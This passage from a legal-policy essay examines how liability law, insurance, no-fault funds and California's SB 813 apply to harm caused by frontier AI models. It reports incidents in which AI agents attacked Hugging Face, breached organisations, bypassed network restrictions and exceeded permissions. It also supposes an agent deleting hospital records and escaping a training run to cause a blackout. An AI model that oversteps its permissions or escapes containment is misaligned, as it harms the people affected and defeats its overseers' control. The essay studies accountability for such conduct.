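OpenAI also controlled how closely it monitored its agents. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Hugging Face could protect its own computers, but it had no control over the test.

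Anthropic's incidents look more like ordinary mistakes. At the end of July, the company disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that staff had configured wrongly (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). The incidents dated back to April, and harmful software from one of the models ran on 15 systems. Liability insurers routinely cover lapses like a wrong setting. But Anthropic deliberately chose to give such capable models hacking tests, and it also chose how thoroughly to check the settings. If Anthropic did not know about the first breach when the others happened, the repetition suggests that its monitoring was weak but does not show that it knowingly accepted the danger.

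Both companies then stopped some of their work. Axios (2026) reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that OpenAI had paused part of the training for its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Chance played almost no part in these pauses, which show that the developers could stop work when they thought the danger justified it.

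Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, American plaintiffs cannot use precautions that a defendant took after an accident to prove negligence, partly because companies might otherwise avoid taking them. But a judge may allow such evidence for another purpose, such as showing that the defendant had control, if the defendant disputes having had it. OpenAI's decisions to pause its agents might therefore help a plaintiff prove that it was able to stop them, without proving that it should have done so sooner.

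On 20 September, about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run, an agent in training got past a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other work in which its most capable models used tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The company may not have expected the exact method of escape, but it already knew about the general danger because it had spent much of the summer dealing with it.

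Chance played the smallest part in OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company shelved the public release planned for October after the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests. OpenAI knew about the problem while it could still withhold the model. If it had released the model anyway and the same fault had damaged a customer's systems, the company would have struggled to call the damage an accident.

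### When is a loss accidental enough to insure?

Before paying, an insurer would ask whether the developer expected or intended the harm. The standard American liability policy for businesses covers an "occurrence", which it defines as an accident, and excludes injury or damage that is "expected or intended from the standpoint of the insured". California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, has a similar rule in section 533 of its Insurance Code. An insurer does not have to pay for a loss that the policyholder caused wilfully, but the policyholder's negligence does not excuse it from paying.

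Insurance law uses "accident" more broadly than people do when they excuse someone. A driver who looks at his phone and hits a cyclist is to blame, but his insurer still pays. French law refuses insurance for intentional fault but lets employers insure against their inexcusable fault because, however serious it is, they did not mean to hurt anyone.

The rule exists because a risk pool cannot work if its members can cause losses whenever they like. If shopkeepers could burn down their own shops and claim the money, insurers could learn little about future fires from past ones, and honest members would pay for the fires that others set.

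An attack planned by an AI agent is not necessarily intentional from the developer's standpoint. In *Liberty Surplus v. Ledesma & Meyer* (2018), a construction company faced a claim that it had carelessly hired and supervised an employee who sexually abused a schoolchild. The employee had acted deliberately, but the California Supreme Court held that the abuse could still be an accident from the company's standpoint. By the same reasoning, the Hugging Face attack could be an accident from OpenAI's standpoint.

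A developer that released a model despite bad test results might be closer to the drug companies in *Travelers v. Actavis* (2017). Local governments accused them of marketing opioid painkillers deceptively and causing widespread addiction. A California appeals court held that the insurer did not have to defend the companies. Part of its reasoning was that the marketing was deliberate and the resulting harm was not unexpected, whether or not the companies wanted anyone to become addicted.

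Developers also publish warnings about their own models, and an insurer might later cite these to argue that a loss was expected. That argument should fail if the warning is general. Anthropic, for example, told investors that an AI catastrophe might exceed the capacity of the whole insurance industry, but knowing that something could happen is different from expecting it, just as drivers know they could crash without expecting to.

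A precise warning about an AI system can complicate the developer's insurance. Suppose a developer publishes a test in which an agent exceeded its permissions in one task in 100,000, and customers then give it a million tasks a day. The developer should expect about ten such events daily, although it cannot predict which customers they will affect. The known frequency makes the risk easier to insure in one way, as it does for sawmill accidents. But the developer also knows the cause and may be able to repair it. American courts differ on how likely a loss must be before the policyholder "expected" it, so the developer could not be sure that its insurer would pay.

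The same warning can also protect the developer. A company applying for insurance must not conceal important facts, and an insurer that discovers concealment may be able to cancel the policy from the start. If the developer disclosed the test result before buying the policy, the insurer cannot claim that it did not know about it.

If a developer discloses a fault before buying insurance, the insurer can charge for it. But a developer that discovers a serious fault halfway through the year and keeps running the model has changed the risk after the insurer set the price.

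Developers could become reluctant to look for faults if finding one might mean losing their insurance. Ramakrishnan argues that liability law already discourages testing. A company that tests thoroughly can use its records to show that it was careful, but the same records may help victims prove that the product caused the harm and that the company knew of the danger, which can lead to punitive damages. An insurer could avoid adding to this reluctance by requiring tests and promising in the policy not to treat a disclosed result, on its own, as proof that the developer expected the loss.

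### Two bills that begin with the developer's decisions

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published model bills for state legislatures. Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* includes a proposed legislative finding that every catastrophic harm caused by an AI model results from the decisions of the people who designed, trained and released it. Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* justifies liability on the ground that developers have nearly exclusive access to the design choices, training data, test results and controls that determine whether a model is safe. Both bills rule out the defence that a model acted autonomously or unexpectedly.

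| | Catastrophic harm bill | Product liability bill |
|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | At least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or illnesses, more than $1 billion of property damage, or major disruption of critical infrastructure | Any harm that state product liability law covers |
| What victims must prove | That the model caused the harm | That the model was defective and caused the harm |
| Who can be liable | Frontier developers that contributed to the model | Frontier developers, distributors and deployers |
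| If another company changed the model | The original developer usually stays liable | The original developer can escape liability if it proves that an unforeseeable change caused the harm |

The first bill adds up the deaths, injuries and property damage that one developer's models cause over twelve months. The accident with the patient records affected about forty people, far short of the bill's threshold of 500 injuries. But if the same agent seriously injured forty patients at each of thirteen hospitals within a year, the total would be 520 and the developer would be strictly liable to all of them.

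Under the product liability bill, courts would have to examine many of the decisions that Ramakrishnan describes. They would consider whether the developer had tested the model with enough rigour and independence, whether a person could realistically have stopped it in time, and whether anyone monitored it after release. A stop button would not help the developer's case much if nobody could press it before the agent finished. The developer would have to keep its records for at least six years, including its reasons for releasing a model despite known risks. If it failed to produce them, the court could draw the inference least favourable to the developer.

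Neither bill requires developers to buy insurance, so a victim might win in court against a developer that cannot pay. The catastrophic harm bill could also prevent developers from insuring themselves. It cancels any contract that requires someone other than a frontier developer to "indemnify, defend, or hold harmless" a frontier developer for liability under the Act. The bill's findings suggest that this clause is aimed at contracts that push liability onto customers. But an insurer also promises to indemnify and defend its policyholder, so a court that read the clause literally would refuse to enforce the policy. The other bill avoids this problem by applying its version of the clause only to companies that build, supply or use the model. A legislature that wanted both strict liability and insurance would need to add an exception for insurers to the catastrophic harm bill.

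### How far does the control reach?

The developer's decisions matter, but so do other people's, and nobody can predict everything a model will do. The finding that every catastrophic harm results from a developer's decisions is therefore too simple.

Weil argues that unpredictability is a reason for strict liability, because negligence law may not make the developer liable when a model does something no known precaution would have prevented. Ramakrishnan thinks it can, because a court can treat the release itself as careless if the remaining danger was too great. A Pennsylvania court held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. A British judge wrote in 1951 that if people could not play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all.

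Ramakrishnan also looked for cases in which a developer argued that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's behaviour, and found none. The developers instead claimed that they had taken reasonable precautions. He expects the unpredictability defence to backfire, because a company that releases a product it knows it cannot control risks punitive damages.

He would change negligence law to make such cases easier to win. If a model clearly malfunctioned, for example by encouraging a user to kill himself, a jury could infer from this alone that the developer had been careless. The developer would then have a strong reason to produce evidence of its precautions.

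Unpredictability is a weak excuse for a developer who exposes people to a known type of danger. The owner of a tiger cannot predict whom it will bite, but he decides whether to keep it and how strong to make the cage. The excuse is better when the type of danger was unknown, which is also the case Fletcher would excuse.

Misuse is a stronger objection. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to rob a digital wallet. The developer provided the lessons, but the beginner chose to steal. Strict liability for every such crime would make developers withhold useful knowledge. A developer might have its model refuse to tell parents the safe dose of a common medicine because a few people would use the answer to harm themselves. The developer could avoid liability this way, but parents would lose useful information.

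He also thinks misuse is hard to insure. An insurer can list most of the ways a self-driving car may cause harm, but a general-purpose model has so many possible uses that neither the developer nor the insurer can do the same.

The catastrophic harm bill makes no exception for misuse. If a terrorist used a model to shut down a power grid, and a court found that the model had caused the harm, the developer would owe damages even if its safeguards had been excellent. This treats the developer as though it controlled the terrorist. Under negligence law, the developer would pay only if its safeguards were inadequate, which matches its real control more closely. But if the developer had been careful, some victims of a catastrophe would go uncompensated unless there were also a fund to pay them.

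Others may also change a model after they obtain it. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a university carelessly retrains a model to diagnose rare diseases and a patient receives the wrong diagnosis. He doubts any court would hold the original developer liable if the developer had no reason to suspect that the university would be careless. Courts have likewise refused to hold manufacturers of non-defective components strictly liable for defects in someone else's finished product, partly because the manufacturers could not insure against every use of a component.

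The product liability bill would excuse the developer in such a case only if the developer proved that the change caused the harm and that it could not reasonably have foreseen the change. Routine retraining does not count as such a change. In the accident with the patient records, the hospital had not altered the model, so both it and the developer could be liable to the patients. The court would divide the cost between them partly by what each knew about the model's risks. That would favour the hospital, because only the developer had seen the agent delete files in a test.

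A developer gives up most of its control when it publishes a model's weights. It can't see who is using the model, repair a fault in every copy or take the copies back. But it had full control over whether to publish, and knew that the decision was irreversible. Ramakrishnan weighs the dangers against real benefits: independent researchers can study the model, the market is less dominated by a few companies, and the model is available to people who defend computer systems as well as to those who attack them.

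The catastrophic harm bill would make the developer strictly liable for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe involving the published model for five years after release. An insurer would know when the liability ends, but could do little to reduce the danger before then. Insurers can normally require a policyholder to repair or withdraw an unsafe product. Here, the insurer would have to judge the model before publication and charge for all five years at once, because the developer could not respond to a higher premium later by withdrawing the model.

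Ramakrishnan points out that a developer could also reduce its expected liability by choosing the more dangerous kind of release, publishing the model for download. If a hacker uses a downloaded copy, victims may never be able to prove which model it was, whereas if the hacker uses the model on the developer's own computers, the developer's records may show what happened. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law counteracts this incentive better than strict liability does, because a court can penalise the choice of release itself.

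### Other companies that have control and insurance

An insurer can cover a company that can prevent accidents, as long as the company does not intend or expect the loss. Nuclear operators control their reactors at least as fully as AI developers control their models, and people who live nearby can do almost nothing to prevent an accident, yet the Price-Anderson Act requires the operators to carry insurance. Airlines also carry insurance, even though people on the ground have no control over a plane. The company's control can even help the insurer, because the company can carry out the safety measures the insurer demands.

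An insurer of a nuclear plant can also rely on government oversight that an AI insurer would lack. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses each commercial reactor, sets its safety rules and keeps inspectors at the plant. An insurer of frontier developers would depend far more on tests that the developers design and run. Fear of liability may discourage developers from testing thoroughly or publishing the results. Ramakrishnan defends negligence law but concludes that lawsuits after the event are not enough. He wants a government body or neutral experts to have the power to ensure that developers investigate the dangers before anyone is hurt.

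## Does an insured developer still have to answer for what it did?

An insurer could fully compensate the man with the penicillin allergy, and he might still want to know why the developer dealt with a known fault by adding a line to the manual. Whether anyone owes him an explanation depends partly on what lawsuits are for.

### A power to make the wrongdoer answer

Goldberg and Zipursky, in *Recognizing Wrongs* (2020), argue for civil recourse, the idea that when someone mistreats another person in a way the law forbids, the victim is entitled to a legal means of responding. Oberdiek (2020), in a review of the book, explains how this differs from an older theory, corrective justice. Under corrective justice, a developer that wrongs a patient owes him compensation from that moment, and the lawsuit enforces the debt. Goldberg and Zipursky, by contrast, think the patient gains a power to bring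 the developer to court to answer for what it did. The case usually ends in money, but a court can also order the developer to stop or award punitive damages.

They argue that the state owes people this power because it does not let them take revenge. Following the philosopher John Locke, they say nobody would have reason to accept the authority of a state that stopped people from enforcing their rights themselves and offered them nothing instead. A fund that paid every patient in full but barred lawsuits would therefore still deny patients something the state owes them.

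Under the theory, only people who have been wronged have a claim. Goldberg and Zipursky concede that it probably cannot explain the uncommon strict liability cases in which the defendant broke no legal standard. If a developer took all reasonable care and its agent still injured someone, the victim has no complaint against the developer under the theory, so Porcaro and Weil have to defend strict liability on other grounds.

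Sie applies the theory to medical AI. Suppose a radiology system misses a tumour and the patient cannot show that a doctor, hospital or developer breached a duty to her. Sie holds that nobody has committed a tort, however badly she is hurt. He would compensate her through a no-fault programme modelled on the American one for vaccines, and he adds that fear of liability should not deter companies from making or using medical AI.

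But a patient seldom knows whether carelessness or bad luck harmed her. The developer of the hospital's agent wronged the patients because it knew about the fault, but they would learn this only from the test log. If a fund pays everyone before anybody reads the log, nobody can tell the patients who were wronged from those who were unlucky. A fund that followed Sie's reasoning would have to let patients see the developer's records before they gave up the right to sue.

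Goldberg and Zipursky derive the duties that tort law enforces from judgements that courts have developed and society largely accepts. Oberdiek doubts that this justifies those duties. AI agents raise a more basic problem, because society has hardly begun to form such judgements about how to test them.

### The case for simply paying

Other writers think victims mainly need money. Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021), in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, contend that AI strengthens the case for replacing negligence claims over medical errors with no-fault compensation. The thesis *Responsibility, Compensation and Accident Law Reform* also defends no-fault systems, and objects that tort law is insensitive to what victims need. For example, a woman blinded by a careless developer's product might receive millions while one blinded by an infection might receive nothing,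 although both need the same help.

Luck also has a large effect on what a defendant owes. If two developers skip the same safety check but only one developer's agent deletes a hospital's records, that developer might owe $12 million while the other, equally careless, owes nothing. *Liability Insurance, Moral Luck, and Auto Accidents* (2007) suggests that liability insurance is a good enough practical answer to the objection that this is unfair. Both developers pay premiums, and the unlucky one does not have to pay the $12 million itself.

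That answer makes a lawsuit look less like one party holding another to account. *In Defense of a Liberal Justice Theory of Torts* summarises the sceptics' case that most defendants are now large organisations, and that those at fault often escape by passing their losses to insurers, employees, customers and shareholders. If the sceptics are right, victims lose little under a fund that bars lawsuits, and they avoid the delay of suing. So it matters what happens to a lawsuit once an insurer is involved.

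### Who runs the defence?

Abraham and Sharkey (2024) estimate in *The Glaring Gap in Tort Theory* that liability insurance pays as much as 80 to 85 per cent of all tort damages, and they complain that no leading theory of tort law gives it a prominent place. Tom Baker's *What is Insurance for Tort Law?* argues that every moral theory of tort law, including civil recourse, should take account of who has insurance for which wrongs. A right to sue is worth much less against a bankrupt start-up with no policy than against an insured one.

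American liability policies usually require the insurer to defend its customer. The insurer pays the lawyers, often chooses them, and normally decides whether to settle. It also has a duty to accept reasonable settlements. Suppose the policy limit is $10 million, the patients offer to settle for $9 million, and the insurer refuses. If a jury then awards $12 million and the refusal was unreasonable, the insurer may also have to pay the $2 million above the limit. This duty protects the developer and encourages the insurer to settle early.

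The cost of a trial has the same effect. Suppose one patient's losses are $400,000, her chance of winning is 60 per cent, and a trial would cost each side $100,000. After legal costs, a trial would bring her $140,000 on average and cost the insurer $340,000. Any settlement between those figures would leave both better off. If a trial would also make the test log public, and the log would add $2 million to what the insurer has to pay the other patients, the insurer would gain by settling for anything up to $2.34 million. She could refuse to settle so that others could see the log, but she would give up a great deal of money.

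Most settlements contain no admission of fault, and many forbid the parties from discussing the case. If the parties settle before discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents, no one but the developer and its insurer may ever see the log. American judges have to approve class action settlements, so the sum becomes public, as it did in Anthropic's copyright settlement, but the evidence may still stay private.

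Civil recourse theory gives no obvious reason to object to this, because the power to demand an answer belongs to the victim, who can sell it. But other hospitals running the same agent, which would have the most use for the information, would get no say in the sale.

In *Two Roads Diverge for Civil Recourse Theory*, Robinette raises car accidents as a difficulty for the theory because insurers came to handle the claims routinely. An adjuster works out who hit whom, applies a few rules of thumb and sends an offer. The driver may never have to explain anything to the person he injured.

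Baker's study of Connecticut injury lawyers, *Blood Money, New Money, and the Moral Economy of Tort Law*, describes moral as well as practical barriers to collecting "blood money", meaning money from individual defendants themselves rather than from their insurers. This reluctance suggests that people attach a different meaning to a payment that comes from the wrongdoer's own money. Lawyers would probably have fewer scruples about collecting from a frontier developer than from an ordinary driver.

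This pattern also applies only partly to the largest developers, because they have so little insurance for their size. When a claim far exceeds the policy limit, the developer's own money is at stake, and it will want its own lawyers in charge. That changes who decides whether to settle, but the developer has at least as much reason as an insurer to keep the log private.

### What the insurer learns

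A careful insurer asks a developer for test results, records of past incidents and the names of the people who approve releases. After a claim, the insurer may also read logs that no victim has seen. The developer therefore answers to its insurer, but in private, and the insurer ordinarily has no duty to pass on what it learns.

Weil's plan to make insurers disclose their risk assessments would change this. He points out that insurers already file their prices and policy wording with state regulators. Those filings would be much less useful than the assessments, because the public might learn from a price increase that an insurer had become worried, but not why.

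The developer also influences how much evidence exists. *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (2026) examines what it calls algorithmic defensive design, in which developers of medical AI shape the records their later liability depends on. The hospital's developer could have built an agent that discarded its notes after each task. An insurer that wants to know what it is covering can refuse a policy unless the agent keeps full logs, which a court can later order the developer to produce. Insurance would then make the developer more answerable to victims. But an insurer interested only in winning lawsuits might prefer sparse records, much as some cyber insurers hired lawyers who concealed damaging information.

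### Is nobody responsible, or are too many people?

Some philosophers doubt that anyone would deserve blame even if every log were public. Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019), in *Mind the Gaps*, distinguish two problems:

- **A responsibility gap** exists when people helped to cause a harm but did not have the kind of control that would make them deserve moral blame for it.
- **A liability gap** exists when nobody has to compensate the victims, who then bear the losses themselves.

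Burton and colleagues trace the liability gap and the responsibility gap to the same causes. The system and its surroundings are complex and unpredictable, and people have handed decisions over to the system. Insurance can help with the liability gap if the law makes someone liable, and a no-fault fund can close it even if the law does not. Neither gives anyone more control over the system, so neither narrows the responsibility gap.

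*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) denies that autonomous systems necessarily create a responsibility gap, an idea it associates mainly with the philosophers Andreas Matthias and Robert Sparrow. If there were a true gap, an investigator could know every fact and still find nobody to blame. The paper contrasts this with the "problem of many hands", using the example of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in March 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, somebody else had failed to check them, and the ferry's design was also flawed. Several people were to blame, and the difficulty was deciding how much blame each deserved.

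The chapter also considers blaming the AI system itself, and finds this absurd at present, because blame and punishment cannot affect a machine.

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks that AI produces too many responsible people. By "responsible" he means answerable, so that others can properly ask a person to explain and justify what he did. In Kiener's view, two conditions are enough:

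1. The person caused the harm.
2. The person had an obligation to guard against that type of harm.

He illustrates this with the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Proof that he drove carefully clears the driver of blame. But he caused the death, and everyone who drives has an obligation to guard against accidents, so the child's parents can still demand an answer from him, even if all he can say is that he did his best and failed. If he dismissed the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, he would wrong them again by disrespecting them.

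When a self-driving lorry hits someone, the software engineers, the testers, the people who designed the controls and the user may all meet both conditions. Kiener worries about how to manage so many answerable people in practice.

David Shoemaker, another philosopher, holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement. On that view, the careful driver does not have to answer for the accident, because it does not reflect the driver's judgement. Kiener offers his own view as the best explanation of what we expect from the driver, but does not claim to have proved it.

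The disagreement matters less for frontier developers than it seems, because so much of what they do reflects somebody's judgement. Even Shoemaker's narrower test would make people at OpenAI answerable for how they set up the experiment that led to the Hugging Face attack. The responsibility gap is more plausible when a system that its makers had tested well causes a harm nobody could have imagined.

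If Kiener is right, an insurer can fulfill only part of what the driver owes. It can pay the parents, but it cannot tell them what he saw or assure them that he takes the child's death seriously.

When several people are answerable for a harm, each can also try to blame the others. A California law, AB 316, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. DLA Piper (2025) notes that defendants can still present evidence of comparative fault, meaning other people's share of the blame, and that nobody yet knows how courts will interpret the bar. In California, then, the hospital's developer could still argue that the hospital was partly at fault.

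### One disaster under three schemes

Suppose that in March 2028 an agent escapes from a frontier developer's training run and disables the software that controls power stations in nine American states. The blackout costs other people $50 billion. Two weeks earlier, an engineer had reported a hole in the barrier around the agent, but a manager had let the run continue. The software's supplier had left a known flaw unrepaired. Victims could collect up to $30 billion from the developer and $2 billion from the supplier. Assume that they could claim for every kind of loss, although American courts often reject claims for purely financial ones.

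Under ordinary liability with $1 billion of compulsory insurance, victims sue the developer and the supplier for negligence. Their lawyers can demand the engineer's report and question the manager under oath. The insurer has little reason to fight, since it will almost certainly have to pay its $1 billion. If the victims win, the developer and the supplier pay everything they have, and the victims still bear $17 billion of the losses. But the developer's bankruptcy would force victims to compete with its lenders for the money, and it would interrupt the lawsuits, so some of the questioning might never happen.

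Now suppose the law makes the developer alone liable, without proof of carelessness, up to a cap of $10 billion, so victims cannot sue the supplier. The insurer pays $1 billion, the developer pays $9 billion, and victims bear the other $40 billion unless the state helps them. A court would only have to decide whether the agent caused the blackout and how to divide the money, so the engineer's report would not matter. The developer keeps $21 billion, which Trout's much higher cap would prevent. Setting the cap at a third of the developer's wealth protects its shareholders at the victims' expense.

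In the last version, a fund pays the victims and the law bars lawsuits. Five developers have each paid $4 billion into the fund. It uses that $20 billion, borrows another $30 billion, and pays every victim in full. The five developers then repay the loan in equal shares, so the disaster costs the developer that caused it $6 billion, the same as each of its rivals. The fund's staff check that each loss came from the blackout and do not need to know why the agent escaped.

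| | Ordinary liability, $1 billion of cover | Exclusive liability, $10 billion cap | Fund that bars lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Insurer $1 billion, developer $30 billion, supplier $2 billion, victims $17 billion | Insurer $1 billion, developer $9 billion, victims or the state $40 billion | The fund, and through it all five developers |
| Whom victims can sue | Developer and supplier, perhaps executives | Developer only | Nobody |
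| What becomes public | Possibly the engineer's report and the manager's testimony, unless settlement or bankruptcy comes first | The cause in outline, and the losses | The number of claims and the total paid |
| What the developer loses | Everything | $9 billion | $6 billion, like each rival |

Victims recover the most from the fund and the least under the cap, but they have the best chance of getting an explanation under ordinary liability. The fund is therefore the best option for anyone who cares only about compensation. Under civil recourse theory, it is the worst of the three because it leaves victims with no one to take to court.

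A real blackout of this size would also bring congressional hearings, regulators and perhaps prosecutors, regardless of the law on compensation. Private settlements and closed funds hide the most about mid-sized accidents, such as one at a single hospital, which probably would not draw that scrutiny. Those are also the accidents other customers could learn from before a disaster.

### Recourse for grave fault

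A legislature could keep the fund and let it recover its money from a developer whose fault was grave, as French insurance funds can after a finding of inexcusable fault. In the blackout, the fund would pay victims at once and then sue the developer for the $30 billion the fund had borrowed. To win, the fund would have to show a judge the engineer's report.

The definition of grave fault decides how often this happens. If it covers only intentional harm, the developer escapes, because the manager did not want a blackout. If it covers all carelessness, the fund has to fight a negligence case after almost every accident, though it was supposed to avoid such cases. A rule for developers that knew of a specific danger and left it unfixed would cover both this manager's conduct and that of the company that added a line to its manual.

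FIVA, the French asbestos fund, seldom used its right of recourse. An AI fund might face more pressure to sue because there are so few frontier developers, and each of the four innocent rivals would save $6 billion if the fund won. The law could also require the fund to publish its reasons for any decision not to sue, so that victims would at least learn what it had found.

### Damages that a developer must pay itself

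Many American states, including California, forbid insurance for punitive damages. According to a review in Jotwell, Baker's explanation is that the defendant owes the community some show of remorse, and passing that obligation to an insurer defeats the purpose of the damages.

In *PPG Industries v. Transamerica* (1999), an insurer rejected a settlement offer within the policy limit, and a jury then ordered the insured company to pay the victim compensation and $1 million in punitive damages. The company argued that it would have avoided the punitive damages if the insurer had settled. The California Supreme Court held that the insurer did not have to reimburse the company for them, because the company would otherwise escape punishment for its own misconduct.

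To win punitive damages in California, a victim needs clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice can include a conscious disregard for other people's safety. If the defendant is a company, the victim must also tie the misconduct to an officer, a director or a senior manager, for example by showing that one of them approved it. In the hospital case, the patients' lawyers would therefore have to find out who saw the test log and who decided that a line in the manual was enough. The rule gives lawyers a financial reason to investigate who knew what, but it also gives executives a reason to avoid hearing bad news.

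Punitive damages would have added nothing to the developer's loss in the blackout, because it had already lost all its money to ordinary liability. The threat of punitive damages works best against a company that can afford to pay them. Jotwell's reviewer adds that bans on insurance may leave victims of the worst conduct with less compensation, since some defendants cannot pay without an insurer.

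### Answering without a lawsuit

A duty to disclose applies even if the victim accepts a settlement. SB 53, the California law that requires developers to publish safety frameworks, has been in force since January 2026. According to the law firm Metaverse Law, it also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents and protects employees who report dangers. The engineer who found the hole in the barrier might have reported it under that protection two weeks before the blackout. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, a third of what the hospital spent on rebuilding its records, so a large developer would probably care more about the publicity than the fine.

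Disclosure laws make a developer answer to the state or the public, but they do not let the man with the allergy require an answer to his own question. His accident might also be too small to count as a critical incident.

A regulator with power over training runs could have asked about the barrier before anybody lost electricity, and made the developer show that the hole had been repaired. Such oversight works even when a developer could never pay for the harm, and a private settlement cannot end it. But victims still need another way to get compensated, and the regulator has to know which questions to ask. American legislators have so far been more willing to bring in private auditors, which raises the question of whether a good audit should protect a developer in court.

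### Does California's SB 813 protect an audited developer?

California's governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. Weil had written in July that the bill had failed, and the version he described, which offered a shield from liability, did disappear. The bill's legal effect weakened with each major revision:

- **April 2025.** A developer could escape liability for injury or property damage if a private body had certified its model at the time, except where the victim alleged intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) warned that immunity removes a reason to be careful and makes injured people absorb losses for which they are not responsible.
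- **A later draft.** Certification would have created a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, as the successive texts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. Victims could still have won by proving otherwise.
- **The signed law.** The legislature removed both the immunity and the presumption.

Under the final text of *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an auditor's compliance with a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer can therefore show a jury the audit as evidence of care, but the jury can disbelieve it.

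Suppose the hospital's developer had passed such an audit. Under the 2025 version, the patients would have lost because nobody had deleted their records on purpose. With the presumption, they would have needed the test log to rebut it. Under the signed law, the jury would hear about both the audit and the test log, and a developer that had not told its auditor about the deletions would look worse than if it had never hired one. The effect on strict liability claims is less clear, since taking care is usually no defence to them.

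Under the law, the state designates expert auditors, called independent verification organisations, but does not certify AI models and expressly does not endorse any system the auditors assess. No company has to hire an auditor, and failing to meet a standard does not by itself make a developer liable. A developer can pay its auditor market rates if the payment does not depend on the result, so the law does not resolve Weil's worry about repeat business.

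The law also does little to inform the public about a particular model. Designated auditors must report each year on their methods, funding and independence, with redactions for trade secrets and security, but they do not have to publish what they found at each company.

The law takes effect on 1 January, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The responsible state agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how it will choose auditors, so a jury may not see one of these audits for some time. Connecticut may favour developers more. Its pilot scheme, according to Weil, lets the state approve up to five such organisations, whose certification would help a company in court without shielding it completely.
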